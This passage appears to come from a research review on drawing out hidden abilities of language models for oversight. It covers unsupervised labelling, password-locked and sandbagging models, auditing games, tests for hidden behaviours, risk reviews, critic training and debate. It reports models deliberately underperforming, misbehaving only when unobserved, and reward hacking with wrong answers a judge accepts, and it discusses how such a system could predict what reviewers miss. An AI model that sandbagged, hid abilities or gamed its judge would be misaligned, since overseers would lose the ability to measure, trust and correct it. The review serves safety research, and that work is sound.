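| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | Not reported |

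The last task matters most for oversight because people scored only about 60% on it. The model did much better than the people who might have supervised it, and it reached nearly its full accuracy without their labels.

The researchers also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored it higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

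ICM can't find a concept that doesn't already stand out to the model. In one test, the researchers invented a rule that the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, ICM also doesn't handle long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt. That rules out many of the programs and agent records that overseers would want to label.

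### Where the gains come from

Most of the ICM algorithm turned out to be unnecessary for these results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. Like the randomly labelled film reviews described earlier, these examples must have helped by showing the model the form of the task. The researchers then tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, and removed contradictions each time. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

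They also found problems with the original tests. A stray space at the end of each prompt probably lowered the scores that ICM had to beat. On the questions that invite misconceptions, the rule for contradictions used the correct labels, because it required all answers with the same correct label to be given the same label. For example, four false answers named London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government. Under the rule, they had to be labelled all true or all false, and they obviously can't all be true. The 90.9% on that test may therefore be too high.

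Shrivastava and colleagues also could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. When comparing replies, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. An overseer would need correct labels to know when to stop, as with weak-to-strong training.

Larger training sets showed a more basic limit of the simple unsupervised methods. When the researchers went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some collapsed. The distinction between elicitation and teaching would predict this, since a model can learn something new from thousands of correct labels but not from its own, which contain only what it could already work out.

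### When coherence tracks truth

It isn't obvious why answers that fit together should be true, since a good liar's answers also fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁ to aₙ as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM uses a close relative of this, predicting each answer from all the others and not only from the earlier ones. As with excess description length, this can be read as the length of a message: −χ is the number of bits needed to send all the answers. Coherent answers make a short message because one pattern accounts for many of them.

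Short descriptions help because a simple pattern is less likely than a complicated one to fit a set of checked answers by luck. If people check N randomly chosen answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on those differs from the accuracy on all of them by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among methods that favour short descriptions, the one with the best worst-case guarantee uses the probabilities closest to the process that generates the right answers. A pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. Coherence should therefore be a good guide to truth when what the model learned in pretraining already fits the truth well.

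The guarantee is weak in practice. For answers that take 100 bits to describe, people would have to check more than 10,000 of them to be 95% sure that the difference is at most 10 points. With no checked answers, which is the case overseers care about here, there is no guarantee, and the researchers have only a conjecture about when the search gives the same result.

Their own example also shows that the most coherent answers can be less accurate than others. A model has to predict which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. But mayonnaise is right for each food only 30% of the time, while mustard is right for burgers, and ketchup for fries, 35% of the time, so choosing the most likely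 combination lowers the expected number of right answers.

Shared human error is a greater danger for oversight. For a model trained only on medical writing from before germ theory, explanations that blame disease on bad air would predict one another very well, and ICM might label them all true. Shrivastava and colleagues cite consistent, widespread mistakes as a reason not to expect simple unsupervised methods to draw out superhuman knowledge.

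### Tests under harder conditions

Most of the tests so far were easy in three ways. Truth was the most obvious difference between the claims, about half the claims were true, and every claim had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested unsupervised prompts and probes, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. No method did well on all three of the harder tests.

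In one test, each mathematics prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of two answers, chosen at random, which added a feature more noticeable than truth. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The failure was more serious with real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes, but these combinations failed on another dataset, labelling comments by toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual content.

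Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. On mathematics, some unsupervised probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every solution was right. For a more realistic test, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, as an overseer might expect in real use, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, whose training had nothing to do with computer security, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one.

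To test the methods on questions with no answer the model could know, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, but all the methods were about as confident on one as on the other. In their March 2026 post about the tests, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they report that bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct.

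To fix these problems, the researchers tried combining many probes and mixing unsupervised training with training on easy cases, but each helped only some of the time. They didn't test ICM, weak-to-strong training or any other fine-tuning, and their models answered without reasoning first, so other methods and newer models might do better. The tests also made the task easier for unsupervised probes in one respect. These probes separate claims into two groups without indicating which group is true, and the researchers used correct labels to decide.

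### Why failures can stay silent

When correct labels exist, a method that has picked out the wrong feature gets a poor test score. Without them, an overseer might look at whether the method's labels are consistent, how confident they are, and how well the method does on benchmarks with known answers. A method that sorts statements by politics could do well on all three. Its labels would be consistent because political views tend to go together, it could be highly confident, and it could still do well on mathematics, where politics doesn't come up.

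Spot checks may not help either. Suppose an overseer uses such a method to find illegal payments among those made by an AI agent, but the model has sorted the payments by whether they come with a plausible explanation. The overseer checks some blatant frauds, which have no explanation, and finds that the method caught them all. The frauds it misses are the well-explained ones, which the overseer would also have missed. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method meant to detect AI lawbreaking that people would miss could seem adequate until it failed catastrophically.

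One recommendation is to test methods on datasets that share the difficulties of real use. An overseer could also run a check that needs no correct labels, by rewriting the explanation attached to a payment without changing the payment. If the method's label changes, the method is responding to the explanation. This check can only reveal reliance on features that someone thinks to vary, and it assumes that the model isn't deliberately interfering with the test.

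## When a model hides what it can do

Every test described so far works best if the model does as well as it can. Suppose an overseer plants 100 bugs in a set of programs and asks a model to review the code, and the model reports ten. It may be unable to find the other 90. It may be able to find many of them, but only with a better prompt or light training. Or it may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

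A model can get the same low score because it lacks an ability, has the ability but doesn't use it, or is holding back. Developers need to teach a missing ability but elicit an unused one. If the model is holding back, a better prompt may not help, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on the next.

A model may perform below its ability even if it has no aims of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers could cause this by accident, for instance by trying to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only hides it. Developers could also do it on purpose, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

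Roger (2025) explains in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* that sandbagging would mislead overseers in two ways. If a model seems worse at hacking than it is, its developer may release it with too little security. The model might also do poor work when people rely on it for safety. In a debate, where AI systems argue for and against a proposal, it might withhold good arguments it knows against a bad proposal. A model that underperforms at finding flaws creates both problems, because overseers lose its warnings and may also conclude that it couldn't write a subtle flaw itself.

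### Locking an ability behind a password

Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a hidden ability they could measure:

1. They fine-tuned a strong model to do a task well. For programming, they used a model with seven billion parameters and solutions written by GPT-4.
2. They fine-tuned a much smaller model to imitate the strong one. It attempted the task but did it badly.
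3. They trained another copy of the original strong model on both sets of answers, so that it gave good answers when the prompt contained a password and bad ones otherwise.
4. They tried to restore the good answers without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when the prompt included it.

The score with the password gives evaluators a known ceiling, which they never have for an ordinary model. The researchers did this for programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and critiques of faulty programs.

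Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability on the tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program.

The critique results matter most for oversight. GPT-4 inserted a bug into each program and explained it, and a model's critique counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to that explanation. A few demonstrations greatly improved the locked model's critiques, but further training never raised its score to the level it reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the locked model couldn't imitate the reference critiques well because the strong model had learned to criticise by reinforcement learning. When they used the strong model's critiques as demonstrations, the gap almost disappeared. An evaluator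 wouldn't have those critiques, so they would underestimate what the model could do.

Poor demonstrations also gave low estimates. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own ceilings, however many examples they had. Burns and colleagues found much the same with weak supervisors. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

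### From one locked skill to another

Evaluators can't write good demonstrations for every task they worry about, so it matters whether unlocking one skill unlocks others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area. In mathematics, training on problems of one type or difficulty unlocked the rest about as well as training on a mixed set. On the exam questions, transfer varied by subject.

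They also locked one model on programming and mathematics together. According to Roger's talk, it solved about 30% of the mathematics problems after training on mathematics and nearly 28% after training only on programming. Training on one skill still unlocked others when each had a different password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

Transfer was poor when the demonstrations came from an area the researchers had left out while locking the model. Roger adds that the good results assume a model can't predict which areas evaluators will train on. That is a reason to pick those areas at random from the full list of tests.

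### When nobody can write a good demonstration

Sometimes people can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. Greenblatt and colleagues imitated this situation by giving the locked models scores but no demonstrations. One method ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts.

This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques if the model's initial answers without the password were good enough. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at math. A model locked to produce random tokens didn't improve.

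Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a hidden ability, however strong, if it never shows up in the samples. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when models can do things that no human demonstrator can, and those are the abilities overseers most want to draw out.

### A harder lock

For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made ordinary password-locked models and others with a stronger lock, which they trained using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal representations. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning, and steering, which means altering a model's activations as it runs.

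On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning brought it out in the tougher models. An evaluator who had tried prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted prompting too much. The difference may be because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program needs hundreds of suitable tokens in a row, so a prompt that partly undoes a lock may be enough for multiple-choice questions but not for programming.

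### Telling which models are holding back

Restoring an ability doesn't show why the model wasn't using it. Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people could identify sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models. Two scored at least ten percentage points lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were decoys that performed as well as they could. The red team could give any model odd habits that didn't affect its scores, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people then had to say which models were sandbagging.

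In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and train probes. It classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three decoys, largely because their odd habits looked suspicious. A probe for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also gave false alarms. The result shows that a capable team with plenty of time couldn't rely on these methods. It doesn't show that they are worse than guessing, because coin tosses would do this badly or worse about 19% of the time.

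In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. Training on one demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model's full performance. The team found the model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, because some decoys also improved after training. Training the models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging, or training them not to refuse requests, had little effect.

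Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags, and a test based on improvement after training flags that model along with 30 of the other 99. Only one flag in 31 would be correct. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because they can use the score after training. But overseers deciding whether to trust the model need to know whether it was sandbagging because, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

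The institute also acknowledges that outside testers often have no access to a model's training, and that there may be nobody who can demonstrate excellent performance on a messy, open-ended task. The experiment covered only tests with clear right answers and ten models in total, including those in an easier trial game.

### A smaller update as a test for hidden behaviour

The blue team's trouble was that training can improve a model whether or not it was hiding anything. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November, try to separate the two by making learning difficult. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let the training change only a randomly chosen share of the adjustable parameters, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up from this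 small update, as in the earlier work on eliciting abilities with very few parameters. They measure

R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training).

A high R suggests a hidden behaviour only if it is higher than the R of a similar model believed not to have that behaviour, or higher than the R for other behaviours in the same model.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. Earlier researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two.

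Kane and colleagues also trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from controls without the behaviour. Limited training distinguished all five, even when the training examples didn't include the instructions that triggered the misbehaviour. When the researchers compared the five models with one another instead of with controls, limited training worked for four, but not for the one that left long tasks unfinished.

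The method also distinguished seven models built by other researchers from the model they started from, although Kane and colleagues had picked cases in which the hidden behaviour was relatively clear. An auditor still has to guess which behaviour to train on, though a related one may be enough. The right share of parameters also varies. For displays of distress by Google's Gemma 3, one experiment needed 15% to 25% and another only 5%. The method can't distinguish the models if the share is so small that none of them learns anything or so large that they all learn.

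These are tendencies that the models could already produce on request, so finding them doesn't show that the method would reveal a hidden skill. To test that, researchers could lock a model's ability to find bugs, train the locked model and a weaker control on the same demonstrations while updating only a few parameters, and see which improves first. Kane and colleagues didn't run such a test or compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

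### Can elicitation put a limit on risk?

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause some particular harm. Elicitation supports this as follows:

1. The test tasks are no harder than what the model would have to do to cause the harm.
2. If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
3. The training gives a worse score to answers that fall short of what the model can do.
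4. Training removes underperformance that it scores badly.
5. So, after training, the model's test score is close to the best it could achieve.
6. If that score is still too low, the model can't cause the harm.

The transfer between locked skills supports premise 2, but the auditing game gives evaluators reason not to rely on it, because training on other tasks failed when a model held back on only some tasks. Training on a random sample of the dangerous tasks can also fail. If evaluators train on a random five of ten tasks and a model holds back on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that they don't train on that one. They can avoid the problem by training on every kind of task they test. This may teach the model something, so the score could be too high, but an overestimate is acceptable in an upper limit on risk.

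Premise 3 is false if nobody can produce or recognise an answer as good as the model's best. People can partly compensate by taking a week to demonstrate something an agent does in five minutes. However, the agent's best approach may not occur to a person, and training the agent to imitate people could then make it worse. Methods that need no outside labels are little help, because they rely on the model's own judgements.

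The locked models are the main evidence for premise 4. Roger also gives a reason to expect it to hold more widely. A model has a good deal of control over what it writes, but training bypasses its reasoning and adjusts its weights in whatever direction makes the good answer more likely. For example, prompts often fail to get an ordinary model to help with harmful requests it was trained to refuse, but fine-tuning it on about ten harmful examples is enough.

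Even if all four premises are true, the limit applies only to the model as tested, and people may later give it better tools or much more training. Roger treats the best performance people could get from a model as a separate, harder question, because evaluators have to build the best tools, prompts and training themselves to answer it.

### Are locked models too easy to unlock?

The evidence for premise 4 comes mostly from models that researchers designed to underperform, and a model that hid an ability for its own reasons might be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection and tested part of it. They had locked their models with a fairly short round of fine-tuning, which other research suggests makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. So they also trained tiny models from scratch to be locked, on a toy task of applying a series of simple functions to four digits.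 Unlocking these models worked, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that were locked after training. This is some reassurance that unlocking doesn't depend on the lock being shallow, though the models had only 18 million parameters.

Another difference, which is harder to test, is that a locked model has seen good answers during training, which may make them easy to bring back. A model with hacking skills beyond anything in its training data would have to work out its best attack by general reasoning, so it would have no stored answers to recover. Roger proposes an experiment in which researchers take a model that is good at mathematics and Welsh, train it to do badly at mathematics in Welsh while keeping both skills otherwise, and then try to restore the combination. Roger and colleagues had not run the experiment at the time of the talk in January 2025.

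A locked model also follows a simple rule, whereas a model with its own reasons for underperforming would have to decide when to do it. Taylor and colleagues think that reasoning about whether to hold back might reveal that the model is underperforming, but that a model that reasons might also resist elicitation.

All these experiments are limited to measuring how much of a known ability comes back. Without a password, evaluators can see that training raised a model's score from 20% to 60%, but not whether the most it can score is 60% or 90%. The success rate on locked models is therefore not an estimate of the success rate on other models, though this doesn't show that real hidden abilities would be harder to draw out. Roger thinks stopping AI systems from holding back is easy while they are below human level, uncertain around that level, and not something to rely on for superintelligent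 systems.

### What METR's judgement rests on

An October 2026 review by METR, a research organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, shows how much can depend on whether a model is hiding its capabilities. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

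A judgement of this kind is sensitive to even a small chance of a hidden ability. Let h be the chance that a model hides a dangerous ability, r₁ the risk of catastrophe if it doesn't, and r₂ the risk if it does. The overall risk is

(1 − h) × r₁ + h × r₂.

If, hypothetically, r₁ is one in 10,000, r₂ is one in 20 and h is 2%, the overall risk is about one in 900, or 11 times r₁. Almost all of that risk comes from the 2% case. Good safeguards would lower r₂, but they were not the main reason for METR's agreement.

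The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make test scores a worse guide to what the models do elsewhere.

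Public use of a released model provides some independent evidence of what it can do. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This is evidence against an ability that nobody has elicited, because many users will have tried many prompts. It is weaker evidence against an ability that the model hides, since the model might hide it from users as well as testers.

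Estimates of ability can be uncertain even when nobody suspects a model of hiding anything. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more generally that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

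The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Outside evaluators with permission to fine-tune the models could go further by training each model on a few expert demonstrations of every dangerous task they can demonstrate, then checking whether its score jumps. A jump would show that the earlier estimate of the model's capabilities was too low, though it wouldn't prove that the model had been sandbagging.

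## What the same abilities give a system with contrary goals

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to measure a dangerous skill can delete that copy afterwards, but an overseer who fine-tunes a model to find flaws will keep using it. The ability to find flaws would also be useful to an AI system with contrary goals (ones its developers and overseers would reject), because it could help the system predict what a reviewer will miss.

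### The reassuring argument

There is a case for thinking that elicitation adds nothing to this danger. Nobody appears to have published it in this form, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. The ability to find flaws is already latent in the model.
2. A system with contrary goals could use a latent ability without being asked.
3. So drawing the ability out for oversight helps the overseer and gives that system nothing new.

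If the argument is sound, overseers who decline to elicit an ability handicap only themselves.

Premise 1 is true of some abilities, such as prompted ChatGPT's ability to find planted bugs, but may be false of the further skill CriticGPT gained in training. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that elicitation doesn't change the model. That is true of a prompt, which affects one conversation, but not of training.

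Premise 2 is harder to support than it looks, because most evidence of latent abilities concerns what people can get out of a model. Redwood Research separates this from what a model might do by itself. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on the dangerous performance a person could get by prompting or modifying a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets a limit on the dangerous performance that something the model encounters in use might unlock. Evaluators use similar techniques for both, but a person can draw 1,000 samples, keep the best and fine-tune the model on it, which a model in use usually can't do by itself.

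A model that produces a certain result in only one of 1,000 samples will almost certainly fail to produce it in a single attempt. If the model can test its attempts and keep trying, it will more likely than not succeed within 1,000 tries.

A model can more easily use abilities that a prompt brings out than abilities that appear only after its weights are changed. It can't ordinarily retrain itself, but whatever it writes becomes part of the text it is responding to. Tsui had to add the word "Wait" to get older models to correct themselves, whereas a reasoning model can write that word on its own.

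This gives four cases:

| Case | Before elicitation | What the system gains |
|---|---|---|
| Latent and usable by the model | The model can use the ability whenever it has a reason to | Little or nothing |
| Latent but not usable by the model | Using it takes many samples, an outside checker or a change of weights | Access, if the change stays in the model |
| Made reliable by training | The model succeeds now and then | Dependable use |
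| Newly taught | The model lacks the ability | The whole ability |

The reassuring argument works only for abilities the model can already use. Sandbagging is the clearest example. A model that hides a skill from its overseers can already use it, so eliciting it helps only the overseers.

Reliability can matter more to a system with contrary goals than to its overseers. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time. An overseer who can check attempts automatically can sample 1,000 and almost certainly get a success. A system that its overseers would catch after a single failure has a 1% chance. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the system's chance also rises to 90%, but the overseer with the automatic check gains almost nothing. An overseer who has to read every attempt would benefit too.

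The risk also depends on which model the overseer trains. Training a separate reviewer doesn't change the weights of the system under review. But developers often use one model for both jobs, as OpenAI did when it had the same underlying model write and review code.

### From judging work to producing it

Training a critic would be less of a concern if it improved only criticism. In mathematics, the improvement often spreads to solving problems.

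Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained three seven-billion-parameter models on 50,000 critiques of answers to questions from educational websites. They then tested how well the models solved problems, without asking for critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training it to imitate GPT-4o's answers to the same questions raised its score only to 50.4%. For the other two models, training on critiques beat the best form of imitation by 3.5 and 10.4 points.

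GPT-4o also wrote the critiques, so they may have taught the smaller models some mathematics. The comparison with imitation shows that critiques make good teaching material, but not that the ability was latent. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average was 52.0%. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared training a model on its own critiques with training it on those of a stronger teacher, DeepSeek R1. After one round of correction, the model trained on its own critiques solved 33.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and the one trained on R1's solved 40.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

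Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, without a teacher, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train some copies of their models only to judge whether their own answers were right, and other copies only to solve the problems. A program supplied the correct verdicts for training the judges. The table shows average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics tests and at judging another model's solutions.

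| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens to solve them. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve judging in the same way. That is true of the two smaller models, but training the largest to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge.

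One likely reason for the carry-over is that judging an answer to a mathematics problem often involves working the problem out, so practice at judging is also practice at solving. This would make carry-over weaker on tasks where flaws are easy to recognise but good work is hard to produce. The effect has also appeared in a model that handles images. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trained such a model to choose the better of two responses, without showing it any written reasons, and it became better at producing responses across a wide range of tasks.

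DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built carry-over into its training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a cycle in which a proof checker helps train a proof writer:

1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as sound (1), sound apart from small errors (0.5) or fatally flawed (0).
2. A model learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. It could earn full reward by inventing flaws in a bad proof, so the researchers trained another checker to test whether the listed flaws were real.
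3. The proof writer started from the checker's weights. It earned rewards for proofs in which the checker found no flaws, and for assessing its own proofs accurately.
4. The writer's new proofs gave the checker harder cases to learn from, and the cycle repeated. In the last two rounds, the models did all the labelling themselves.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a long search in which it both wrote and checked proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results don't show how much of the proof writer's skill came from inheriting the checker's weights, because the proof writer also learned from the checker's rewards.

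Keeping the two sets of weights apart may not prevent carry-over either, because a system that learns from a checker's feedback can pick up some of the checker's skill. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model learned to revise its answers using feedback from a separate checker with fixed weights. The reward depended only on the final revision, yet the model's first attempts also improved, even with no checker present.

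Gains from training sometimes don't carry over to new questions. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) used checkers to train models that handle images and text. On one test, accuracy on new questions rose from 65% to 73%. On another, five of six set-ups improved on the questions used in training, but only two improved on new ones, and the average on new questions fell by 1.4 points.

These experiments all measured whether models got better at doing what people wanted. None tested whether training a model as a critic also makes it better at producing flawed work that reviewers accept, which would help a system with contrary goals.

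### When both sides are equally skilled

Suppose the system and its reviewer are copies of the same model. The system knows where it left a flaw, while the reviewer has to search for it. But the overseer can run many reviewers, test the work and decide which parts get the most attention. Making both sides more capable doesn't obviously favour either, since the larger models that Saunders and colleagues tested were better critics but also produced work that was harder to critique.

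What the overseer does after finding a flaw matters as much as skill at finding flaws, so a reviewer who is good enough under one policy could be far too weak under another. Let c be the chance of catching any one deliberate flaw, and assume each catch is independent of the others. If the overseer takes the system out of use after the first catch, the chance that any flaw gets through is 1 − c, or 10% when c is 0.9, because the system has to succeed on its first attempt. If the overseer only corrects the flaw and keeps using the system, the chance that at least one of 20 flaws gets through is 1 − c²⁰, or 88%.

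Debate is an attempt to turn equal skill to the overseer's advantage. In the version that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems, often copies of one model, argue for opposite answers. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Each debater is as good at finding flaws in its opponent's case as its opponent is at finding flaws in its own.
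2. A false claim is harder to defend against such an opponent than a true one.
3. So a model that learns to win debates will learn to argue for the truth.

The argument depends most on premise 2, and the early evidence on it was mixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The gains were smaller and less consistent in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), where the judge saw everything on many tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments came from debaters finding evidence for the judge instead of helping the judge check an argument.

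### Newer tests of debate

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this form of debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote the solution. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, with gains of 14 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It had no clear effect in the other two.

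Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a critic with no more knowledge than the judge can add little. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

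People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

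After the debate, 57.6% of people had the right answer, which is not far above guessing with only two answers to choose from. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The debate clearly changed minds in the right direction, but this experiment doesn't show that it made people reliable judges. When copies of the same AI model discussed a question as a jury, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it.

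Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested premise 2 more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a bias, such as a preference for longer or more technical answers. This moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. They also never gave both sides the same style. If both debaters learned to use it, some of the effect might cancel out, which is what equal skill is supposed to achieve.

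The result most relevant to systems with contrary goals comes from a training experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one Gemini model to play two roles: Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised Alice's solutions. A weaker model judged whether Alice was right. If Alice's reward was r, Bob's was 1 − r, so each could gain only at the other's expense.

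Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with Bob. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. The added stability was more valuable, because an overseer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

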